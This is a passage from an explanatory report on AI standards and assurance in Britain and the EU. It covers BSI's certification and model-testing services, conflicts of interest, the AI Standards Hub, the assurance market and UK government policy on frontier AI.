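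BSI's wording was also too broad, and the citation did not change that. EN 18286 supports the Act's requirement for a quality management system. Other standards, covering risk management, data, accuracy and cybersecurity, were still in development, according to the October update of European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025). The recruitment firm would have to show by other means that its training data and its tool's accuracy met the law.

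The early announcement probably did little harm, because the Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for recruitment tools and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed the rules partly because volunteer committees at CEN and CENELEC had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the standards the law depended on.

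BSI's marketing overstates who needs a third-party conformity assessment. Its slides from March and July 2026 both state that any provider or deployer of high-risk AI in the EU will need one. Article 43 of the Act lets providers of most Annex III systems, including recruitment tools, carry out the assessment themselves. Outside assessment is for certain biometric systems and for products that already need it under other laws. Deployers, the organizations that use a system, do not have to go through a conformity assessment. If the recruitment firm believed the slides, it might pay for an assessment that the law does not require.

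### Testing the model itself

BSI's AI Performance service is closer to what most people think it means for BSI to approve an AI product. The client and BSI agree on the scope, then the client sends BSI its model, a dataset and its reported results. BSI runs tests, checks the client's figures and issues a report and a confirmation letter. Some of the metrics come from the ISO/IEC reports on bias and robustness. BSI also offers an "AI Mark of Trust" that clients can show to customers.

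Suppose the recruitment firm claims that its tool agrees with experienced recruiters on 91% of applications. BSI could run the tool on 5,000 past applications and confirm the figure. That would be much better evidence about the tool than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it would not show whether 91% is good enough. The firm also supplies the applications, and if they were all for office jobs in London, the result might not hold for nursing jobs in Glasgow. BSI also assesses whether datasets are suitable, so it might point this out in its report, but an employer who saw only the mark would not know.

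Clients can also send BSI a file of the model's predictions instead of the model. BSI can check the arithmetic, but it cannot tell from the file alone whether the product on sale made those predictions. A buyer should therefore ask for the full report and find out which version BSI tested and whether BSI ran the model.

The service's first client was DeepEyeVision, a Japanese company developing AI to detect eye disease. Corsight, a facial recognition company, later received the Mark of Trust. According to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*, BSI examined how the system performed on controlled datasets, whether it was biased and how it coped with poor-quality data. BSI also examined how the company managed the system. The article reports that Corsight met "defined benchmarks" but does not give them. A police force would need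 the numbers, especially how often the system matches a face to the wrong person.

In March 2026 the service covered classification, object detection, image segmentation and biometrics, but not systems that generate text. BSI moved into that area in October, when it launched its language model scheme. Singal reports that it launched schemes for high-risk biometrics and product risk management at the same time.

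### Biometrics and medical devices

In March 2026 the RvA gave BSI temporary accreditation to assess biometric AI under the AI Act. The accreditation covers remote identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd), emotion recognition, and systems that sort people into categories by physical or behavioural traits, according to BSI (2026).

Accreditation is a step towards becoming a notified body, but an EU member state still has to designate the organization. BSI said in November 2025 that it was being evaluated for designation. Its *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* page describes it as an "accredited certification body", and it also lists a document on its fees as an AI notified body. The fee list suggests that BSI is ready for the role but does not prove it has been designated. A company that needs a notified body should check the EU's public register before signing a contract. It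 may also have a choice of assessor. Biometric Update's *Dekra to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reports that the German company Dekra also offers assessments of these systems.

BSI already has official status for medical devices. Its Dutch company is a notified body under EU device law, and its British company is an approved body, the UK equivalent. If a manufacturer applies for approval of an AI tool that finds fractures on X-rays, BSI audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews the technical file, including the clinical evidence. This goes further than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit because the reviewers have to judge whether the evidence supports the product's intended use, though they rely mainly on the manufacturer's own studies.

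From August 2028, the EU assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements. Naderi and colleagues expect it to include checks on models and datasets. If a notified body is not satisfied with the manufacturer's tests, it will have to run its own. The AI Act does not apply to a device sold only in Great Britain, so BSI would assess that device under UK medical device rules alone.

### The conflict of interest

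BSI runs the committee that represents Britain in writing AI standards. It also sells the standards, trains people to use them, assesses whether organizations are ready for certification, and certifies them. This gives it a financial reason to favour standards that create work for auditors and to be lenient with clients who pay for several services. BSI lists certification bodies among the organizations that helped develop EN 18286.

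The main protection is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which bars certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems and requires them to keep their training general. A BSI trainer can explain to the recruitment firm what an impact assessment should contain, but cannot write one for it. If another company in the same group has advised a client, the certification body normally has to wait two years before certifying that client. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS check that certification bodies follow these rules.

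The rules reasonably address the worry that BSI might audit its own advice. They do less about a problem that every commercial certification body has, which is that clients choose and pay their auditors. A strict auditor can lose business to a lenient one, and accreditation only limits how lenient an auditor can be.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not govern how committees write standards. The safeguards there are that BSI's staff do not decide the UK's position alone and that competitors can sell certification to the same standards. Outsiders could more easily judge how well these safeguards work if they could see who had argued for what. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how European AI standards are written (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request concerns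 the European system as a whole, not BSI in particular.

### Does certification improve results?

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether organizations with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates have fewer AI failures than similar organizations without them. The standard is still new, and there is no complete public record of AI failures.

Research on older management standards is moderately encouraging. In 2010 David Levine and Michael Toffel compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, some of which had adopted the quality standard ISO 9001. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Levine and Toffel matched adopters with similar companies, but matching cannot fully rule out the possibility that well-run companies are more likely to seek certification.

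Certification can also fail badly when a company deliberately deceives its auditors. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone and hid it from TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body auditing its quality system. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. A recruitment firm could similarly mislead an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor by showing test results from one version of its tool and selling another.

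## What does the AI Standards Hub do, and how far does UK policy rely on standards?

The AI Standards Hub helps people find AI standards, understand them and take part in writing them. It neither publishes standards nor certifies anyone. UK policy relies on standards a good deal because Britain has no general AI law. Since 2023, governments have given regulators broad principles to apply and looked to standards for much of the detail. The government that took office in July 2026 still favours standards, but for the most advanced AI it has turned mainly to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests new models.

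### How the Hub began

The Hub came out of the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan from September 2021. Ministers announced a pilot on 12 January 2022 in the UK government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, would lead it, with support from BSI and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which maintains the country's measurement standards. Ministers hoped the Hub would help attract investment now that the UK had left the EU, and the technology minister, Chris Philp, wanted Britain to "lead the world in developing AI standards".

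The full Hub opened on 12 October 2022. In Computer Weekly's *Turing launches government-backed AI standards information hub*, Scott Steedman, then BSI's director-general of standards, named ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the most important standards for businesses and promised that BSI would champion it. The standard was published more than a year later. BSI now sells certification to it, so the Hub, a public service that teaches companies about AI standards, also helps BSI find customers.

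The Turing Institute contributes research and links with universities, BSI contributes knowledge of how committees write standards, and NPL contributes expertise in measurement. For example, if two laboratories test the same model and report different error rates, measurement expertise can help determine whether the test data, the method or chance explains the difference.

The accreditation body UKAS became involved later and does not appear in either of the 2022 announcements. The AI Standards Hub still defines itself as a partnership of three, but its page about the organizations behind it now describes UKAS as well. At the Hub's 2026 summit, a UKAS manager gave the partners' welcome together with staff from the three partners. UKAS's involvement probably reflects the Hub's growing interest in how to check that companies meet standards, which is the work UKAS oversees.

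### What the Hub offers

The Hub divides its work into four "pillars": an observatory, community, training and research.

The main part of the observatory is a searchable database of AI standards, published and in development. It covers standards from many bodies, while BSI's catalogue covers only what BSI publishes. If a council's draft contract for software to help assess benefit claims cited the 2023 British edition of ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, the database would lead the council to the European edition that replaced it in 2024. The database would not provide the text, which the council would usually have to buy. Other libraries on the site track government strategies and laws that affect AI standards.

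The community work consists of workshops, events and online forums. The training covers both the procedure for making standards, such as how a committee reaches a decision and when outsiders can comment, and the content of standards, such as what good practice in AI looks like. A disability charity worried about recruitment software might understand the harm well but not know that a draft standard on the subject was open for comment, or what sort of comment a committee could act on. Training in procedure would probably help that charity more than a course on machine learning.

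The research pillar produces surveys of existing standards, analyses of gaps and policy recommendations. Two people who have worked on the Hub, Uzma Chaudhry and Florian Ostmann, also co-wrote *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a 24-author study from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It compares international risk management standards with frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which leading AI developers describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. It aims to find where the two agree, where they differ and what each could take from the other.

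The comparison is useful because the two kinds of document differ in scope. A general risk management standard covers anything that might affect an organization's goals. A frontier framework usually starts with a short list of catastrophic dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and describes what the developer will do if a model comes close to posing one. A developer could follow the general standard faithfully but give those dangers little attention, or write a detailed framework but neglect more ordinary risks. The research also has a direct route into standards work, because James Gealy, the study's second author, edits ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, the planned specification for testing systems that generate text.

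### The summits in London and Glasgow

The Hub held its first Global Summit in London on 17 and 18 March 2025, with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the UN human rights office and the non-profit Partnership on AI. According to the AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2025*, the first day covered the state of AI standards, including who gets to help write them. The second day covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, and how AI safety researchers and standards writers could collaborate more closely.

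The two groups had good reason to meet. Safety researchers are often the first to know how a new model can fail, while standards committees may lack members who have tested a frontier model. The committees know how to get competitors and governments to agree on a text, but this takes years, and researchers may have little patience for it. The speakers included the director of AISI, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, and officials from Chinese, Kenyan and Canadian organizations that work on standards.

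The second summit took place in Glasgow and online on 16 and 17 March 2026. The OECD, the UN human rights office and the Partnership on AI returned as partners, and The Data Lab and Responsible AI UK joined them. The AI Standards Hub's *Global Summit 2026* describes a more practical programme, with an emphasis on measurement and assurance. One panel discussed how standards bodies could act on the Seoul Statement, a commitment to inclusive and "human-centred" AI standards that an international standards summit had adopted in December 2025. Anyone could watch online, but only invited guests could attend in person.

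### Who runs and pays for the Hub now?

The UK government has backed the Hub from the start, first through the culture department and the Office for AI, then through DSIT. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT. The government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (2026) presents the change as a way to put technology at the centre of economic and social policy.

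*Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that the business department took charge of AI adoption and emerging technologies, the culture department received the government's AI incubator, and a new department serving the prime minister received AISI. In September, ministers admitted that parts of DSIT still had no department to move to, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026). The Hub's most natural sponsor is now the enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, but anyone planning to rely on the Hub for several years should ask which department funds it.

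Ostmann, who led the work on the Hub at the Turing Institute, has moved to the London School of Economics. At the time of the Glasgow summit, Arcangelo Leone De Castris, a research manager at the institute, was helping to develop the Hub and leading the institute's AI governance work for BridgeAI, a programme that helps businesses adopt AI.

NPL, meanwhile, has taken on a larger role. It supplied seven of the speakers in Glasgow, compared with three from the Turing Institute. It also leads the new Centre for AI Measurement, which, according to techUK's *One year on*, is meant to supply common benchmarks and metrics so that buyers can compare different assurance companies' findings. The centre could develop the measurements themselves, which the Hub was never set up to do, but it could also compete with the Hub for money and attention.

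### Principles without an AI law

Rishi Sunak's government set out five principles for AI (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a means of redress) in its 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It asked existing regulators to apply them in their own fields and chose not to propose an AI law. It intended standards to help regulators and companies put the principles into practice.

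If a bank uses AI to assess loan applications, its regulator is expected under the fairness principle to consider whether the model treats applicants fairly. The principle does not define fairness in numbers, and the government has left that detail to standards writers. The bank might therefore turn to the ISO/IEC report on bias, but the report leaves the user, in this case the bank, to choose the measure and the acceptable gap.

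Existing law still applies, so the bank could not excuse unlawful discrimination by pointing to a limit it had set for itself. But the arrangement works much better if the regulator specifies the measure it expects, or at least challenges the bank's choice.

### The market for AI assurance

Somebody also has to check whether companies do what they claim. Assurance is the government's term for measuring and evaluating an AI system's trustworthiness and telling others the result. BSI's audits and model tests are examples. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, is a plan to expand the market for AI assurance. DSIT counted 524 companies in this market and put its contribution to the economy at £1.01 billion in 2024.

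DSIT also estimated that the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly nineteen times the 2024 figure, if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. But in June 2026 Sue Daley of techUK, the technology trade association, spoke of potential sixfold growth over the next decade. Both forecasts depend on companies buying much more AI and paying outsiders to check it, and neither covers the quality of those checks.

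Quality was one of the problems DSIT set out to address. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the department found that assurance firms also faced a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems they assess, and the pace of change in AI. An auditor who cannot see a model's training data or past test results may have to rely heavily on the client's own account.

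DSIT planned four actions in response: a consortium to professionalise the market, a skills framework, a study of the information that auditors need from their clients, and a fund for new assurance tools. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the fund at £11 million. A year after the roadmap came out, techUK still described the fund as about to open for applications.

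The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium started work in June 2026, led by BCS, the professional body for IT. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the other founding members as BSI, UKAS, NPL, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (which studies AI's effects on society) and two individual experts, one of them Adam Leon Smith of ART/1.

The consortium has a year to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information auditors need. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes these as the groundwork for a professional certificate, probably for AI auditors first. This would fill a gap, because accreditation covers companies such as BSI but not individual auditors. But a voluntary code mostly binds people who are already willing to follow it. The membership also leans towards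 organizations that audit, accredit or train, which stand to gain from a bigger market. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only founding organization whose main concern is the public that AI affects.

### The Burnham government's position

GOV.UK now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The label does not cancel the policy, and work has continued. In September, techUK reported that all three of the consortium's projects were under way. Kanishka Narayan, the junior minister who welcomed the consortium in June, now attends Cabinet as AI minister. The consortium's first term ends in mid-2027, and whether it is renewed will be an early indication of the new government's commitment.

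Ministers have said more about frontier AI. In October, Narayan promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards. The same day, AISI published its priorities in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It said it would work with developers on good practice that could "later inform formal technical standards", and that it did not want to impose requirements on them.

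On 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails". One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing their risks. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

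"Standards" may not mean here what it means at BSI. AISI can write down good practice after talking to a handful of developers, without the public comment and votes that a BSI or ISO standard needs. This is far quicker, and AISI's staff have tested the models in question, but people who use AI or are affected by it have no guaranteed say. AISI's guidance can then serve as a first draft for an international committee such as SC 42.

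A domestic law looks further off. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that ministers want international agreement before they introduce one, although there is pressure in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). Earlier, in October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

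Reynolds's worry is reasonable, since Britain is a small market compared with the US or the EU. But relying on goodwill is also risky, because AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over models for testing. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AISI got its access back after 17 days. A British law might not have prevented this, because the companies would still have had to choose between the two governments' demands, and a voluntary standard would have done even less to prevent it.

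Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a larger role for the standards system. AISI would help set requirements for companies that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would accredit the companies that met them. Public bodies would then have a list of suppliers they could trust. The government could do much of this through purchasing rules, without waiting for an AI law.

### What BSI argues

When the consortium launched, BSI's chief executive, Susan Taylor Martin, said it was critical to separate credible AI governance from "unchecked claims", and argued that standards let people do this. Steedman had put more weight on economics in 2022, arguing that international standards would give everyone working on AI a common language and so help to realise its economic potential.

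BSI also uses surveys to make its case. In July 2026 it reported that 24% of organizations had an AI governance programme, and in November it reported 38%. Adoption is unlikely to have risen that much in four months, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in when BSI asked, whom it asked or what it counted as a programme. Either figure suggests that most organizations lack a programme, and BSI sells training, assessments and certification to such organizations. That commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to check the sample and the wording of the question before repeating them.

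### Are standards a good way to govern AI?

Critics of relying on standards mainly argue that standards take too long, that industry has too much influence over them, that they handle human rights badly, and that they cannot replace laws.

The complaint about speed is hard to dispute for frontier AI. AISI says AI progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and a formal standard usually comes later than the practices it describes. Publishing guidance first and standardising it later is a sensible response.

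BSI can respond to concerns about industry influence by pointing out that its committees need broad agreement and that anyone may comment on a draft. The Hub promises special consideration for groups that standards work has traditionally left out, such as civil society and small companies. Both replies are fair, but neither helps a charity cover the cost of attending meetings for years. Free training makes it easier to start taking part, but funding for time and travel would probably help more.

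The human rights complaint is that some questions should not be settled by consensus. A committee can agree on how to test a facial recognition system's accuracy for people of different ethnic groups, but Parliament and the courts should decide whether the police should scan people's faces at a protest, because the protesters' rights should not depend on a compromise among camera makers, police forces and consultants. The Hub has responded by making the UN human rights office a partner in both summits. Standards writers can therefore hear the concern early, but the office cannot veto what a committee publishes.

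The last complaint is the most serious, because a company can ignore a voluntary standard, and someone it harms cannot sue it for that alone. Supporters generally agree that standards should work alongside law, and the government promised in 2022 that the Hub would "complement" regulation. In the EU, the AI Act imposes legal duties, and following a standard is one way to meet them. Britain's sector regulators can use standards in the same way where they have the powers, for example in medical devices. But Britain has no AI law for frontier developers that a standard could complement.

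### Has the Hub widened participation?

The Hub has made it easier to learn about AI standards. A small company or charity can search the database or watch a summit without joining a committee. The summits have also brought human rights officials and AI safety researchers into discussions that might otherwise have involved only standards professionals.

There is much weaker evidence that the Hub has changed who writes the standards. Non-profits still had only a handful of seats on ART/1 in 2023, the year after the Hub opened. Without comparable figures from before the launch and from recent years, nobody can tell whether the Hub has changed who takes part.

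The summits' speaker lists give a rough idea of whom the Hub reaches, and the trend is not encouraging. London had speakers from the Ada Lovelace Institute, Demos, the Mozilla Foundation, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe and the Paradigm Initiative, which works on digital rights in Africa. None of the five had a speaker among the 67 listed for Glasgow, 17 of whom worked for BSI, NPL, the Turing Institute or UKAS. Glasgow's more technical theme may partly explain this, and the UN human rights office still sent three speakers. BSI and the Hub could test the Hub's reach better by publishing each year how many people from under-represented groups joined a committee after using the Hub, how many were still there two years later, and whether any of their comments changed a text.
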